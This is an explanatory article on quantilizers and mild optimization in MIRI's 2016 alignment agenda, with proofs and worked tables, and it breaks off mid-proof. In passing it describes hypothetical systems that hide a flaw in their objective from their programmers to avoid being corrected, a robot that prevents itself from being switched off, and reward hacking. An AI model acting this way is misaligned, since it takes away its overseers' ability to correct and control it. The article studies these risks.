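# Quantilizers and mild optimization in MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda

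## Maximizing a flawed objective, and MIRI's 2016 plan

Mild optimization is the problem of building an AI system that achieves its goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to do it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed it as one of eight open problems in making advanced AI act as its operators intend. All four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Jessica Taylor, the paper's first author, had proposed the best-developed answer, the quantilizer, in 2015. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random among the better actions in a probability distribution its designers trust. Both ideas come from a worry about agents that maximize an objective.

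In decision theory a utility function U gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows for certain which outcome an action will bring, so it weighs each one by its probability. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes w, and P(w | a) is the probability of w if the agent takes a. If utility is simply money, a bet that pays 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives several readings of these probabilities, among them objective chances and the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The case against maximizing goes through on any of them. An expected-utility maximizer, or maximizer for short, is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility,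 and AI researchers commonly use it as a model of an ideal agent.

The abstract of Taylor's quantilizer paper, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives an example of what can go wrong. A maximizer has the task of winning money on the stock market. Its utility function counts only money, so a plan that happens to crash the market loses no points for the crash, even though the designers care about crashes. The utility function they wrote down is the proxy utility, U, and the harm an action does that U leaves out is the hidden cost, c. The designers get U(a) − c(a) from an action a, but the agent ranks its actions by U alone.

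Suppose the agent has three strategies open to it, with these invented figures in millions of dollars:

| Strategy | Proxy utility U | Hidden cost c | Value to the designers, U − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a broad index fund | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Trade quickly on public news | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Set off a wave of automatic selling and bet on the fall | 200 | 10,000 | −9,800 |

A maximizer that finds only the first two strategies picks the second, and its designers are pleased. With the same utility function but a more thorough search, it also finds the third, picks it, and crashes the market.

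### Why a stronger search makes a flawed objective worse

Taylor and her co-authors illustrated this point with a hypothetical video game. Programmers train a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, using the game's score as the reward. A weak learner can raise its score only by playing better. A stronger one may come across glitches that yield enormous scories, and it will then exploit them and ignore the rest of the game. Improving the learner has made it less likely to win as the programmers intended. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a real case from hardware design. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported on a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and selects candidate designs, meant to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into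 a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution on a simulated board that had only the features its designers thought relevant.

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. Quantilizers address one variety in particular, extremal Goodhart. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a mathematical post on quantilizers in step-by-step decision problems, explains that an agent that optimizes a proxy aggressively is likely to land outside the domain where the proxy is valid. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the available actions to a heap of apples. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely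 safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing among only bad apples. A human trader drawing on ordinary habits would almost never come up with the third strategy in the table, but a maximizer that can find it will use it every time.

Proxies that a machine learns from data have the same weakness. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk by Taylor, gives an example from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a picture that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) correctly labelled a panda with 57 percent confidence. After they made a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the picture, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. A classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and still give its highest "gibbon" score to something that isn't a gibbon, and searching for high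 scores is a good way to find such pictures.

Taylor and her co-authors quote the AI researcher Stuart Russell to explain why optimizing an objective can harm the things it omits rather than leave them unchanged. If the state of the world depends on n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, an optimizer will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective holds them back. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Even a tiny advantage on the task can justify a major disruption, since the disruption doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

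Amodei and colleagues grant that designers can repair the objective for a harm they foresee, say by adding a penalty for broken vases. But a room holds many other things the system could damage, from electrical sockets to the paint on the walls, and listing them all may not be feasible. Taylor and colleagues add a difficulty that appears only in very capable systems. Programmers who discover a flaw in an objective will want to correct it, and a corrected system would stop pursuing the old objective. A learner that can represent these facts about its programmers therefore does better on its current objective if it conceals the flaw.

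If the proxy matched what the designers want on every available action, more search would only help. People build learning systems largely because they find solutions that nobody thought of, but the same ability lets them find loopholes in a flawed objective. A designer who wants the new solutions without the loopholes must either write a better objective or limit the harm a bad one can do. MIRI pursued both approaches in its 2016 agenda.

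### The 2016 agenda

MIRI's earlier research took no position on what advanced AI would look like. In May 2016, MIRI announced a second line of work for the narrower case in which techniques similar to the machine learning of the day succeed in creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason across domains about as well as people do (MIRI, 2016). Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch published the full agenda that July.

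In the talk that MIRI later published, Taylor set out three assumptions behind the agenda. The first was that future AI systems would probably resemble more powerful versions of existing ones and still rely heavily on something like deep learning. The second was that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades. The third was that building "task-directed" AGI was a good idea that researchers could already begin to study. Taylor was not confident that all three were true, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. There were also reasons to pursue the agenda without accepting the first two assumptions. Someone who doubted that AGI would look like machine learning might still find its machine-learning parts the easiest to study now, and someone who expected a long wait might still work on the short-wait scenarios because they were more urgent.

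A task-directed system pursues a semi-concrete objective such as "cure cancer" or "build a million houses", with some human help in clarifying the goal and checking the plans. Taylor contrasted this with a system that aims to learn human values and do whatever people would approve of after enough reflection. The hope was that task-directed systems would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which researchers could work on the more ambitious kind under less time pressure. The choice matters for mild optimization because a system can finish a task of limited scope, such as building a million houses, and then stop, while it is much less clear when a system would have finished improving the world.

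The agenda's eight topics are these:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: getting a classifier to notice when its training data leave a new case undecided, and to ask a person.
2. Robust human imitation: training a system to carry out a difficult task the way a trusted human would.
3. Informed oversight: having a system supply what its overseer needs to judge its work, such as a list of the books from which its story borrows.
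4. Generalizable environmental goals: giving a system the goal of a real sandwich in the room, as opposed to a camera image that looks like one.
5. Conservative concepts: teaching a system an idea of "screwdriver" that leaves out freak cases, such as extremely tiny screwdrivers that are cheap to make.
6. Impact measures: penalizing large side effects, such as stripping the neighbours' houses for building materials.
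7. Mild optimization: designing systems that stop when they have achieved the goal pretty well.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing the reasons that almost any goal gives a system to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

Taylor and colleagues required safeguards to keep working on systems far more capable than any that existed, so they ruled out fixes that depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They also had in mind guarantees that would look extreme in ordinary machine learning, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

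The last three topics address the same difficulty in different ways, as an example from Taylor's talk illustrates. A robot that walks over and makes a sandwich has a 99.9 percent chance of success. Part of the remaining risk is that a person switches the robot off before it finishes. A plan that prevents such interruptions might raise the chance to 99.9999 percent, and a maximizer will choose that plan even if its designers described the sandwich perfectly. An impact measure would penalize the interference. Mild optimization would let the robot stop searching once it found the 99.9 percent plan. Work on instrumental incentives would aim to remove whatever the robot gains by blocking the switch.

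Taylor and colleagues placed the eight topics under two broad approaches, whose names they took from Soares and Fallenstein. Value specification means writing or learning an objective that is closer to what people want. In the stock-market case, it would put the stability of the market into U and so shrink c. Error tolerance means designing systems that avoid serious harm even when the objective is wrong, and it accepts that some hidden cost will remain. Taylor and colleagues did not assign each topic to an approach, and they called the line between the two blurry because people also value protection against fallible programmers. But a chart in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the July announcement, puts mild optimization and six other topics under error tolerance, and environmental goals under high reliability.

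High reliability had been the main subject of MIRI's 2014 agenda. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of how an ideal agent should reason, divided into four topics: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove, and how it can reason about successors smarter than itself. They took computer chess as their precedent. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the full tree of moves. No machine could carry out that search in practice, but it gave later programmers something to approximate. A similar theory of ideal reasoning would apply to AI of any design. The 2016 agenda gave up some of that generality to focus on problems that machine-learning researchers could recognize as part of their field.

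"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was closer still to existing practice. Amodei and colleagues, at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, picked five problems they judged ready for experiment: side effects, reward hacking (satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose), oversight when human feedback is limited, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar settings. They thought that discussing accidents did not require talk of superintelligence, which could lead to imprecise speculation. Taylor and colleagues aimed at systems well beyond the state of the art, and by their own account spent more time surveying new directions than building on established ones. The two lists still overlap a good deal, partly because Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", had suggested many of the initial ideas for MIRI's. For instance, MIRI's chart lists impact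 measures as another name for "domesticity" in the 2014 agenda and as roughly similar to "avoiding negative side effects" in "Concrete Problems". The chart shows no counterpart to mild optimization in either document.

In May, Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, who made up half of MIRI's team, committed to spending most of their time on the new agenda for at least a year. In July, MIRI said it would split its research time about equally between the new agenda and the old one.

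## Mild optimization compared with satisficing, low impact and early stopping

Taylor and colleagues introduce mild optimization with three imagined systems. The first is told to make paperclips, and it uses every resource and trick it can find to make as many as is physically possible. The second is told to make only 1,000, but it works just as hard to be certain that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. The third is penalized for side effects, and it uses all its resources to keep bystanders from noticing it as it goes about its daily tasks.

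Neither the smaller goal nor the penalty reduced the system's effort, though in each case the designers want a system that does "not try so hard". Taylor and colleagues describe a mild optimizer as one that puts in enough effort to be fairly sure of a fairly good result, with plans that are clever but not as clever as it could make them. They offer this as an intuition and consider it an open problem to formally model a system that tries as hard as necessary and no harder. Many AI systems in 2016 already fit the description because they lacked the resources and ability to do more, but this would become harder to rely on as systems improved.

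In *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a request to paint one car pink. A mild system paints one car and stops. Other systems might fill galaxies with pink cars, or keep trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of their car-painting score. Limiting the goal, lowering the standard for success, penalizing side effects and cutting the search short all look like ways to get the mild behavior.

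### Goals with a ceiling

Suppose the designers write a goal that the system can finish. Let U be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. The expected utility of a plan a is then just its chance of success:

EU(a) = P(at least one car is pink | a)

Like the sandwich-making robot, an agent that maximizes this quantity can nearly always gain by making success a little more certain. For example, if a robot with a tin of paint has a 0.999 chance of success, and painting and guarding a thousand spare cars would raise it to 0.9999, the larger plan scores 0.0009 higher. U counts only pink cars, so harm to anyone else doesn't lower the plan's score. According to Arbital, the worst case arises if for every prospect there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy, because the agent then has reason to use up all the energy in the universe.

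John Danaher's essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies summarizes a similar argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A sensible agent never assigns zero probability to the hypothesis that it has failed, because its senses might be wrong. After making a million paperclips, it can still raise the probability that it has succeeded by making more, or by building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

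*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the argument applies equally well to a goal of making ten paperclips. It also notes that the argument is weaker when the time horizon is short or the goal is easy to fulfil, because the agent then gains less from building infrastructure than from pursuing the goal directly. A deadline helps because, if the car has to be pink by noon, the agent gains nothing from checking it at one o'clock, though it still has every reason to do all it can before noon. One participant in the reading group suggested capping the energy the system may spend, and added that the cap would "somehow" have to cover all activity under the system's control. That is hard because a system can get other machines or people to spend energy on its behalf.

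### Plans that are good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisfice" in 1956 for settling on an option that is good enough, which he thought living things generally do. Bostrom suggested building agents that work this way. A satisficer has a threshold t and accepts any action a for which EU(a) ≥ t. With t at 0.95 in the pink-car problem, the robot with the tin of paint easily meets the threshold and has no reason to pursue the last thousandth of expected utility. According to Arbital, this rule at least permits mild optimization.

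Satisficing also permits extreme plans, because the rule sets a minimum and no maximum. If the threshold is a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets it. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a system must have a 99.9 percent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible. If that strategy has more than a 99.9 percent chance of reaching the target, the system can adopt it and stop searching. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. A satisficer could even meet its threshold by building a maximizer.

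*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, defines a satisficer as selecting the first action above the threshold, so a satisficer's behaviour depends on the order in which it comes up with plans. Satisficing would be safe enough if easy plans always came first, as they tend to for people. But a machine may search in a different order, and it might find "make as many as possible" early because that plan is short and requires no counting.

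Danaher, in the IEET essay, was unsure what to make of these arguments. Bostrom's replies rest on possibilities that look outlandish, and it is hard to judge whether they would become likely in a very advanced system. The objection to thresholds shows that an extreme plan is acceptable to a satisficer, but it does not give the probability that the satisficer will choose it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) bears on that missing probability. In one small example, three outcomes receive the values 10, 5 and 0 in each of the six possible orders. The satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and chooses among these with equal probability. It is certain to choose one of the first two outcomes under two of the orders, and has an even chance of doing so under the other four. Averaged over all six, it chooses one of that pair two-thirds of the time, as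 often as a maximizer would. If the pair represents what an agent can still reach after gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, satisficing does not reduce the tendency to seek power here. The paper proves that the tendency holds for satisficers in a much more general setting. This is a tendency across possible goals, so it doesn't predict what a satisficer with one particular goal will do.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends replacing optimization with a form of satisficing in which a system must meet several thresholds at once and pushes no single objective to the extreme. The paper contrasts an AI that maximizes GDP with one whose task is to ensure that everyone has enough without overshooting planetary boundaries. Such upper limits exclude some plans that a minimum alone would allow, but they cover only the excesses that someone thought to list,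 so they would not have stopped the robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" from knocking over the vase.

Google DeepMind's researchers had a different objection. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they argue that limiting how strongly an agent optimizes restricts its planning and execution on harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones, and they don't expect the added safety to justify these restrictions. This was a forecast, and they acknowledged that researchers had yet to try most methods of limiting optimization in frontier systems.

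### Low impact

A mild painter and a low-impact painter may both leave the rest of the world alone, but for different reasons. Taylor and colleagues discuss a way to measure impact that they take from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The designers choose a null policy ∅ as a baseline, and a variable V that sums up the state of the world in a few key features. The impact of a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is then

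Impact(π) = D( P(V | π), P(V | ∅) )

where D is a distance between two probability distributions, for instance the least work needed to reshape one into the other. A system that changes nothing about V compared with the baseline scores zero.

Suppose a system is asked to build a house for its operator while keeping this impact score low. Living in the house would affect the operator's career and the local economy for years, and all of that counts as impact. The system might therefore score better by building the house and then preventing the operator from going in. An agent that minimizes its impact as hard as it can will look for every such reduction.

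In Arbital's comparison, a mild agent would get its impact fairly low and then stop trying to reduce it. It would have no incentive to search through strange plans for a slightly lower score, so it would be less likely to find a subtle flaw in the impact measure. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), a later paper by Armstrong and Levinstein, addresses the further problem that almost anything useful has some impact, so designers must also make sure that the impact is not too low. Its remedies include deliberate loopholes that permit one specific large effect.

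Conversely, mild optimization alone does not ensure low impact, because a plan can take very little effort and still have enormous effects. For example, a mildly optimizing system might find an easy process that ends up filling the galaxies with pink cars. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to combine mild optimization with a low-impact penalty and a small, clearly achievable goal. He defended the combination as basic security practice, in which engineers try to make each part safe, assume it may still contain a flaw, and design the rest of the system to cope with that flaw.

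Even exact definitions of these properties would not tell designers how to train a system to have them. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) argues that a formula for the desired motivation does not show how to instil it, and that whatever led a trained system to make its first few paperclips may lead it to make more. According to the paper, most of the early work on low-impact AI lies in learning how trained systems generalize.

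### Stopping early and staying weak

Machine-learning engineers already use techniques that limit optimization. Regularization adds a penalty to the training objective to favour simpler or more robust solutions. Early stopping ends training before the model fits its examples as closely as it could. Both guard against overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Taylor and colleagues call early stopping an example of ad hoc mild optimization. They also cite work from 2009 that used regularization to learn less extreme policies.

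Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, fit early stopping into a standard account of why a trained model falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall = optimization error + estimation error + approximation error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent the ideal solution. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the world. Optimization error arises when training stops short of the best fit to that sample. Engineers who use early stopping leave some optimization error in on purpose.

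Engineers need a signal for when to stop training. With overfitting, they can stop when the model starts to do worse on examples they kept out of training. Designers whose objective omits something they care about have no such examples to check. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimization of a flawed objective becomes harmful, and they conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Early stopping also limits only training, so the resulting system may still search as hard as it can for a plan when deployed.

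Game designers limit how many moves ahead a computer chess opponent searches, because efficient chess programs are vastly stronger than human players. Taylor and colleagues see this as a response to a goal that is hard to specify, which is to challenge the player but not too much. The opponent is mild only because it can't find the better moves, and it would play them if it searched deeper. This kind of safeguard fails the agenda's requirement that protection not depend on a system's inability to think of a strategy.

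### Proposed research and the problem of measurement

Taylor and colleagues called mild optimization a wide-open field. As a possible first step, they suggested penalizing displays of high intelligence, as measured by some intelligence metric. The penalty would have to lead a system to reach its goal quickly and with few wasted resources, not just to act less intelligently. If the penalty were carelessly designed, the painter could reduce it by spilling the paint or taking a year to finish.

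"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" also proposed a series of environments like classic Atari games, with glitches that only a particularly clever sequence of actions could exploit. Researchers could then compare methods by whether they scored highly without using the glitches. Such a test is easy to mark because the experimenters planted the glitches themselves. But they could also forbid each glitch they had planted, which would teach them nothing about flaws they had missed, so the paper asked for algorithms that would avoid glitches in a way likely to generalize. Yudkowsky expected less from toy problems. In the Arbital entry, he wrote that the central difficulty was that a mild system might hand its work to one that is not mild. This seemed hard to reproduce with the machine learning of the day, and he favoured theoretical analysis that sets aside limits on computing power.

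Another direction was to extend the quantilizer to settings where the distribution of actions it samples from is hard to specify. Taylor and colleagues also hoped that work on the agenda's eighth topic, averting instrumental incentives, would help. If a system did not tend to modify itself or move its computation elsewhere, designers might tune its capabilities until its results were just good enough, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start to maximize.

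Penalizing excessive optimization requires a way to measure it, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was "not yet clear how to measure optimization". They knew of related metrics. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence scores an agent by how well it performs across a very wide range of environments. Empowerment, a metric by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, scores how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Both measure what an agent is able to do, but a measure for mild optimization would have to capture how much of that ability the agent uses. A chess grandmaster, for example, is as able in a friendly game against a child as in a title match, but may use much less of that ability. By the Arbital entry's standard, the measure would also have to count any optimization that the system starts elsewhere. Taylor and her co-authors knew of no earlier attempt to regularize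 against excessive optimization.

Later researchers approached the measurement problem by asking how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a formal score relative to a utility function, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that definitions based on behaviour easily become too permissive. Without further conditions, any object counts as pursuing whatever it cannot influence, so a stone counts as pursuing cheese it cannot affect. The 2024 measure may already avoid this result, since it gives a score of zero to a mouse in a grid with no cheese, but the 2025 paper argues that altered versions of the example still cause problems.

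Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, came closer to what the agenda lacked by separating effort from ability. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, the model's tower reaches 16, and full use of its skill at measuring blocks would give 17. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's ability by testing it on each part of a task separately, then compared this with its performance on the whole task. They tested eight models available in early 2025, and most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Models measured a block fewer times when finding its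 height was only one step in a larger task, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

A low score on this scale can result from careless work. When the task was to build the tallest tower, a few more measurements would have improved the tower with little extra effort. The formula also treats all gains in the result alike, so an agent raises its score as much by exploiting a glitch as by playing well.

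## How a quantilizer works and what it guarantees

A quantilizer limits optimization without having to measure it, by capping how many times more likely an action can be than it is in a distribution the designers trust. Jessica Taylor set out the design in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", a paper for a 2016 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. If the trusted distribution reflects how likely a person is to take each action, the agent behaves, as MIRI put it, like a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximizer. It is directed towards good outcomes, perhaps by novel routes, by the utility function and towards safer, more predictable strategies by the distribution.

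### The definition

The designers supply the proxy utility U, a base distribution γ that gives each action a a probability γ(a), and a number q between 0 and 1. Write U(a) for the expected proxy utility of action a. A q-quantilizer chooses its action as follows:

1. Rank the actions in γ by U(a), best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under γ, until the total reaches q.
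3. Discard everything below that point.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

Suppose an agent has to raise money for a school roof. The base distribution describes what a typical parent would do, and U is the money raised, in thousands of dollars. With invented figures and q = 0.2, the choice looks like this:

| Action | U | Probability under γ | Probability under the 0.2-quantilizer | Probability ratio |
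|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a local firm to sponsor the roof | 40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Hold an auction | 20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Hold a raffle | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Hold a bake sale | 5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The first two actions have a total probability of 0.15, so the agent keeps 0.05 of the raffle's probability to reach 0.2 and discards the rest, along with the bake sale. It then divides the remaining probabilities by 0.2 so that they add up to 1. On average, the typical parent raises 9.5, the quantilizer 22.5 and a maximizer 40.

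In symbols, let H(a) be the total probability under γ of all the actions ranked above a. The quantilizer's distribution Q is then

Q(a) = γ(a) / q, if H(a) + γ(a) ≤ q

Q(a) = (q − H(a)) / q, if H(a) < q < H(a) + γ(a)

Q(a) = 0, if H(a) ≥ q

The middle line covers an action that straddles the cut-off, like the raffle. Two actions with the same U need a tie-breaking rule. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems with full proofs and allows any order among tied actions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* instead divides the probability at the cut-off among tied actions in proportion to γ. Taylor's guarantee holds under both rules.

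The top fraction q is measured by probability under γ, which is easy to miss in short definitions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, describes a random choice from the top percentile of actions. Suppose there are also a million fraudulent schemes that would each raise more than the sponsor, and that γ gives them a total probability of 0.0001. The top tenth of the list, counted by number of actions, would consist entirely of fraud, but a 0.2-quantilizer would commit fraud with a probability of only 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005.

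At q = 1 the agent keeps the whole distribution and copies γ. As q shrinks it becomes more selective, and in the original four-action example it always asks the sponsor once q is 0.05 or less. As q approaches 0, Carey notes, a quantilizer takes the best action in γ's support, the set of actions with nonzero probability under γ. Unlike an unrestricted maximizer, it will not rob a bank at any q if γ gives that action zero probability.

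*Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, a question-and-answer page, points out that no practical system could run this procedure exactly, because it would have to calculate the expected utility of every possible action. An agent can approximate the procedure by estimating the cut-off and then drawing actions from γ until one meets it, which takes about 1/q draws on average. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), thought this took too many draws for the optimization it provides. At q = 0.01 the agent needs about a hundred draws to get log₂(100), or fewer than seven, bits of optimization, where each bit halves the range of outcomes it will accept. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The main attraction of the quantilizer is what Taylor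 could prove about it.

### The bound on hidden costs

The proof starts from a cap on each action's probability:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

An action wholly above the cut-off has a probability equal to the cap, and an action wholly below it has probability zero. For an action that straddles the cut-off, q − H(a) is smaller than γ(a), so the action's probability is below the cap. A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore make an action at most ten times as likely as it was under γ.

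Now let c be any hidden cost that is never negative. The expected hidden cost of using the quantilizer is

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

Each term on the left is no larger than the matching term in the middle, because c is non-negative and multiplying both sides of the cap by it preserves the inequality. (This step would fail if an action could have a hidden benefit, since c would then be negative.) So a 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 10 times that of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

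The proof doesn't depend on the proxy utility U, so the bound on hidden cost would hold even if the designers wrote a plus sign in U where they meant a minus. They also don't need to know what c is or to have thought of the harm in question. This is why the quantilizer counts as a form of error tolerance.

The same inequality limits the chance of any particular disaster. Let c be 1 for actions that cause the disaster and 0 for all others, so that the expected cost is the disaster's probability. In one of MIRI's examples, a system that has to cure cancer could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. Suppose γ gives all plans of this kind a combined probability of one in a billion. The probability that a 0.01-quantilizer adopts one of them is then at most one in ten million, however highly they score on U.

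### A trading example

Take 1,000 trading plans, each with probability 0.001 under γ. The plan with the highest U sets off a market crash that costs 1,000, and the other 999 have no hidden cost. An agent that copies γ has an expected hidden cost of 0.001 × 1,000, or 1. More selective agents fare as follows:

| Agent | Plans it chooses among | Chance of a crash | Expected hidden cost | Limit set by the bound |
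|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of γ (q = 1) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | none |

Both quantilizers reach their limit exactly, so no general proof could replace 1/q with a smaller multiple. They reach it because the plan that causes the crash is at the top of the ranking, the worst possible place. If that plan ranked 500th, neither quantilizer would ever choose it, and both would do better than the copy of γ.

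The bound is relative to γ's expected hidden cost, so whether 100 times that cost is tolerable depends on how harmful γ is. A trader with a one in ten chance of crashing the market is unsafe by ordinary standards, even if it satisfies the bound. Designers who want a small q need a base distribution γ with a very small expected cost.

### Choosing q

Suppose the designers are confident that γ's expected hidden cost is at most k. What they get from the quantilizer, counting hidden costs, is then at least

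E_Q[U − c] ≥ E_Q[U] − k / q

Carey justifies the assumption about k by treating γ as a teacher's demonstrations. A good teacher may leave a behaviour out of the explicit instructions, but should at least show it properly in the demonstrations.

Lowering q raises the proxy utility E_Q[U], but it also raises the possible loss k/q. For the school roof, the guaranteed value in thousands of dollars is:

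| Limit on γ's hidden cost, k | q = 0.05 | q = 0.15 | q = 0.4 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 23.3 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −20 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 5 | −60 | −6.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

When k is 0.5, always asking the sponsor gives the best guarantee. As k grows, the best cut-off moves down the list, and at k = 5 the designers should settle for an agent that copies the typical parent. They can find the best cut-off by extending it for as long as the next action's U is above the value guaranteed so far. At k = 3, for instance, the sponsor and the auction together guarantee 6.7. The raffle is worth 10, so including it raises the guarantee to 8.8, but a bake sale is worth only 5 and would lower it. Once k passes 9.5, no value of q guarantees a positive result, and designers who rely on the guarantee should leave the agent switched off.

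Quantilizing therefore helps most when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one. If all of γ's actions score about the same on U, departing from γ adds risk and gains almost nothing.

### Why no other strategy does better

Many other rules would keep an agent close to γ, but Taylor proved that none achieves higher expected proxy utility than the quantilizer while giving the same protection against hidden costs.

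Let S be any strategy that offers this protection, so that E_S[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c] for every non-negative cost c. Suppose S takes some action a* with a probability above the cap γ(a*)/q. Consider the case where all the hidden cost lies on that action, with c(a*) = 1/γ(a*) and c = 0 everywhere else. The expected cost is γ(a*) · 1/γ(a*) = 1 under γ and S(a*)/γ(a*) > 1/q under S. This contradicts the assumed bound, so S cannot exceed the cap on any action.

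An action outside γ's support, meaning one that γ never takes, adds nothing to γ's average cost, so its own cost could be arbitrarily large without contradicting anything the designers know. Carey concludes that a strategy with any chance of taking such an action has no guarantee.

To maximize expected U within the caps, a strategy can give the action with the highest U as much probability as its cap allows, then do the same for the second best, and continue until the probability runs out. The caps add up to 1/q, so there is always enough room for a total probability of 1. Any other strategy leaves a higher-ranked action below its cap while giving probability to a lower-ranked one. Moving some of that probability to the higher-ranked action would raise the expected utility, or leave it unchanged if the two actions tie. The resulting distribution is exactly Q.

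The theorem explains why a quantilizer chooses at random. An agent that always takes the 50th-best trading plan makes that plan 1,000 times as likely as it is under γ, even though the choice may look moderate. If that plan causes the crash, the agent does as badly as a maximizer. A satisficer that settles on one acceptable plan has the same weakness.

Carey applies this to methods that combine imitation with optimization. One such agent might score each action by its proxy utility plus a bonus for resembling what people do, then take the highest-scoring action. This agent still puts all its probability on one action, even though it seems close in spirit to a quantilizer. The problem is worst when actions form a continuum. If an action is a price anywhere in a range, and γ spreads smoothly over that range, then each exact price has probability zero under γ. The guarantee therefore doesn't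 cover an agent that settles on one price, however typical that price looks.

### Costs that an adversary places

The optimality proof can also be read as a game. The designers choose a strategy S, and then an adversary who knows S decides which actions carry hidden costs. The adversary has a budget: the average cost under γ may not exceed k. The most damaging move is to put the whole cost on the action with the highest probability ratio S(a)/γ(a), because that is where each unit of the budget does the most harm. The designers are therefore sure of

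E_S[U] − k · max S(a)/γ(a)

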